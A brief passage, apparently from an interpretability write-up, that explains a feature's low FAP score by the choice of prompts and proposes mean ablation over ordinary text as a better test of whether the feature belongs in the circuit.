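The choice of prompts may also have contributed. If the changed prompt still joins two names with "and", this feature's activation hardly changes, so its FAP score is low however much the model relies on it. Mean ablation over ordinary text, where "and" seldom joins two names, would better test whether the feature belongs in the circuit.
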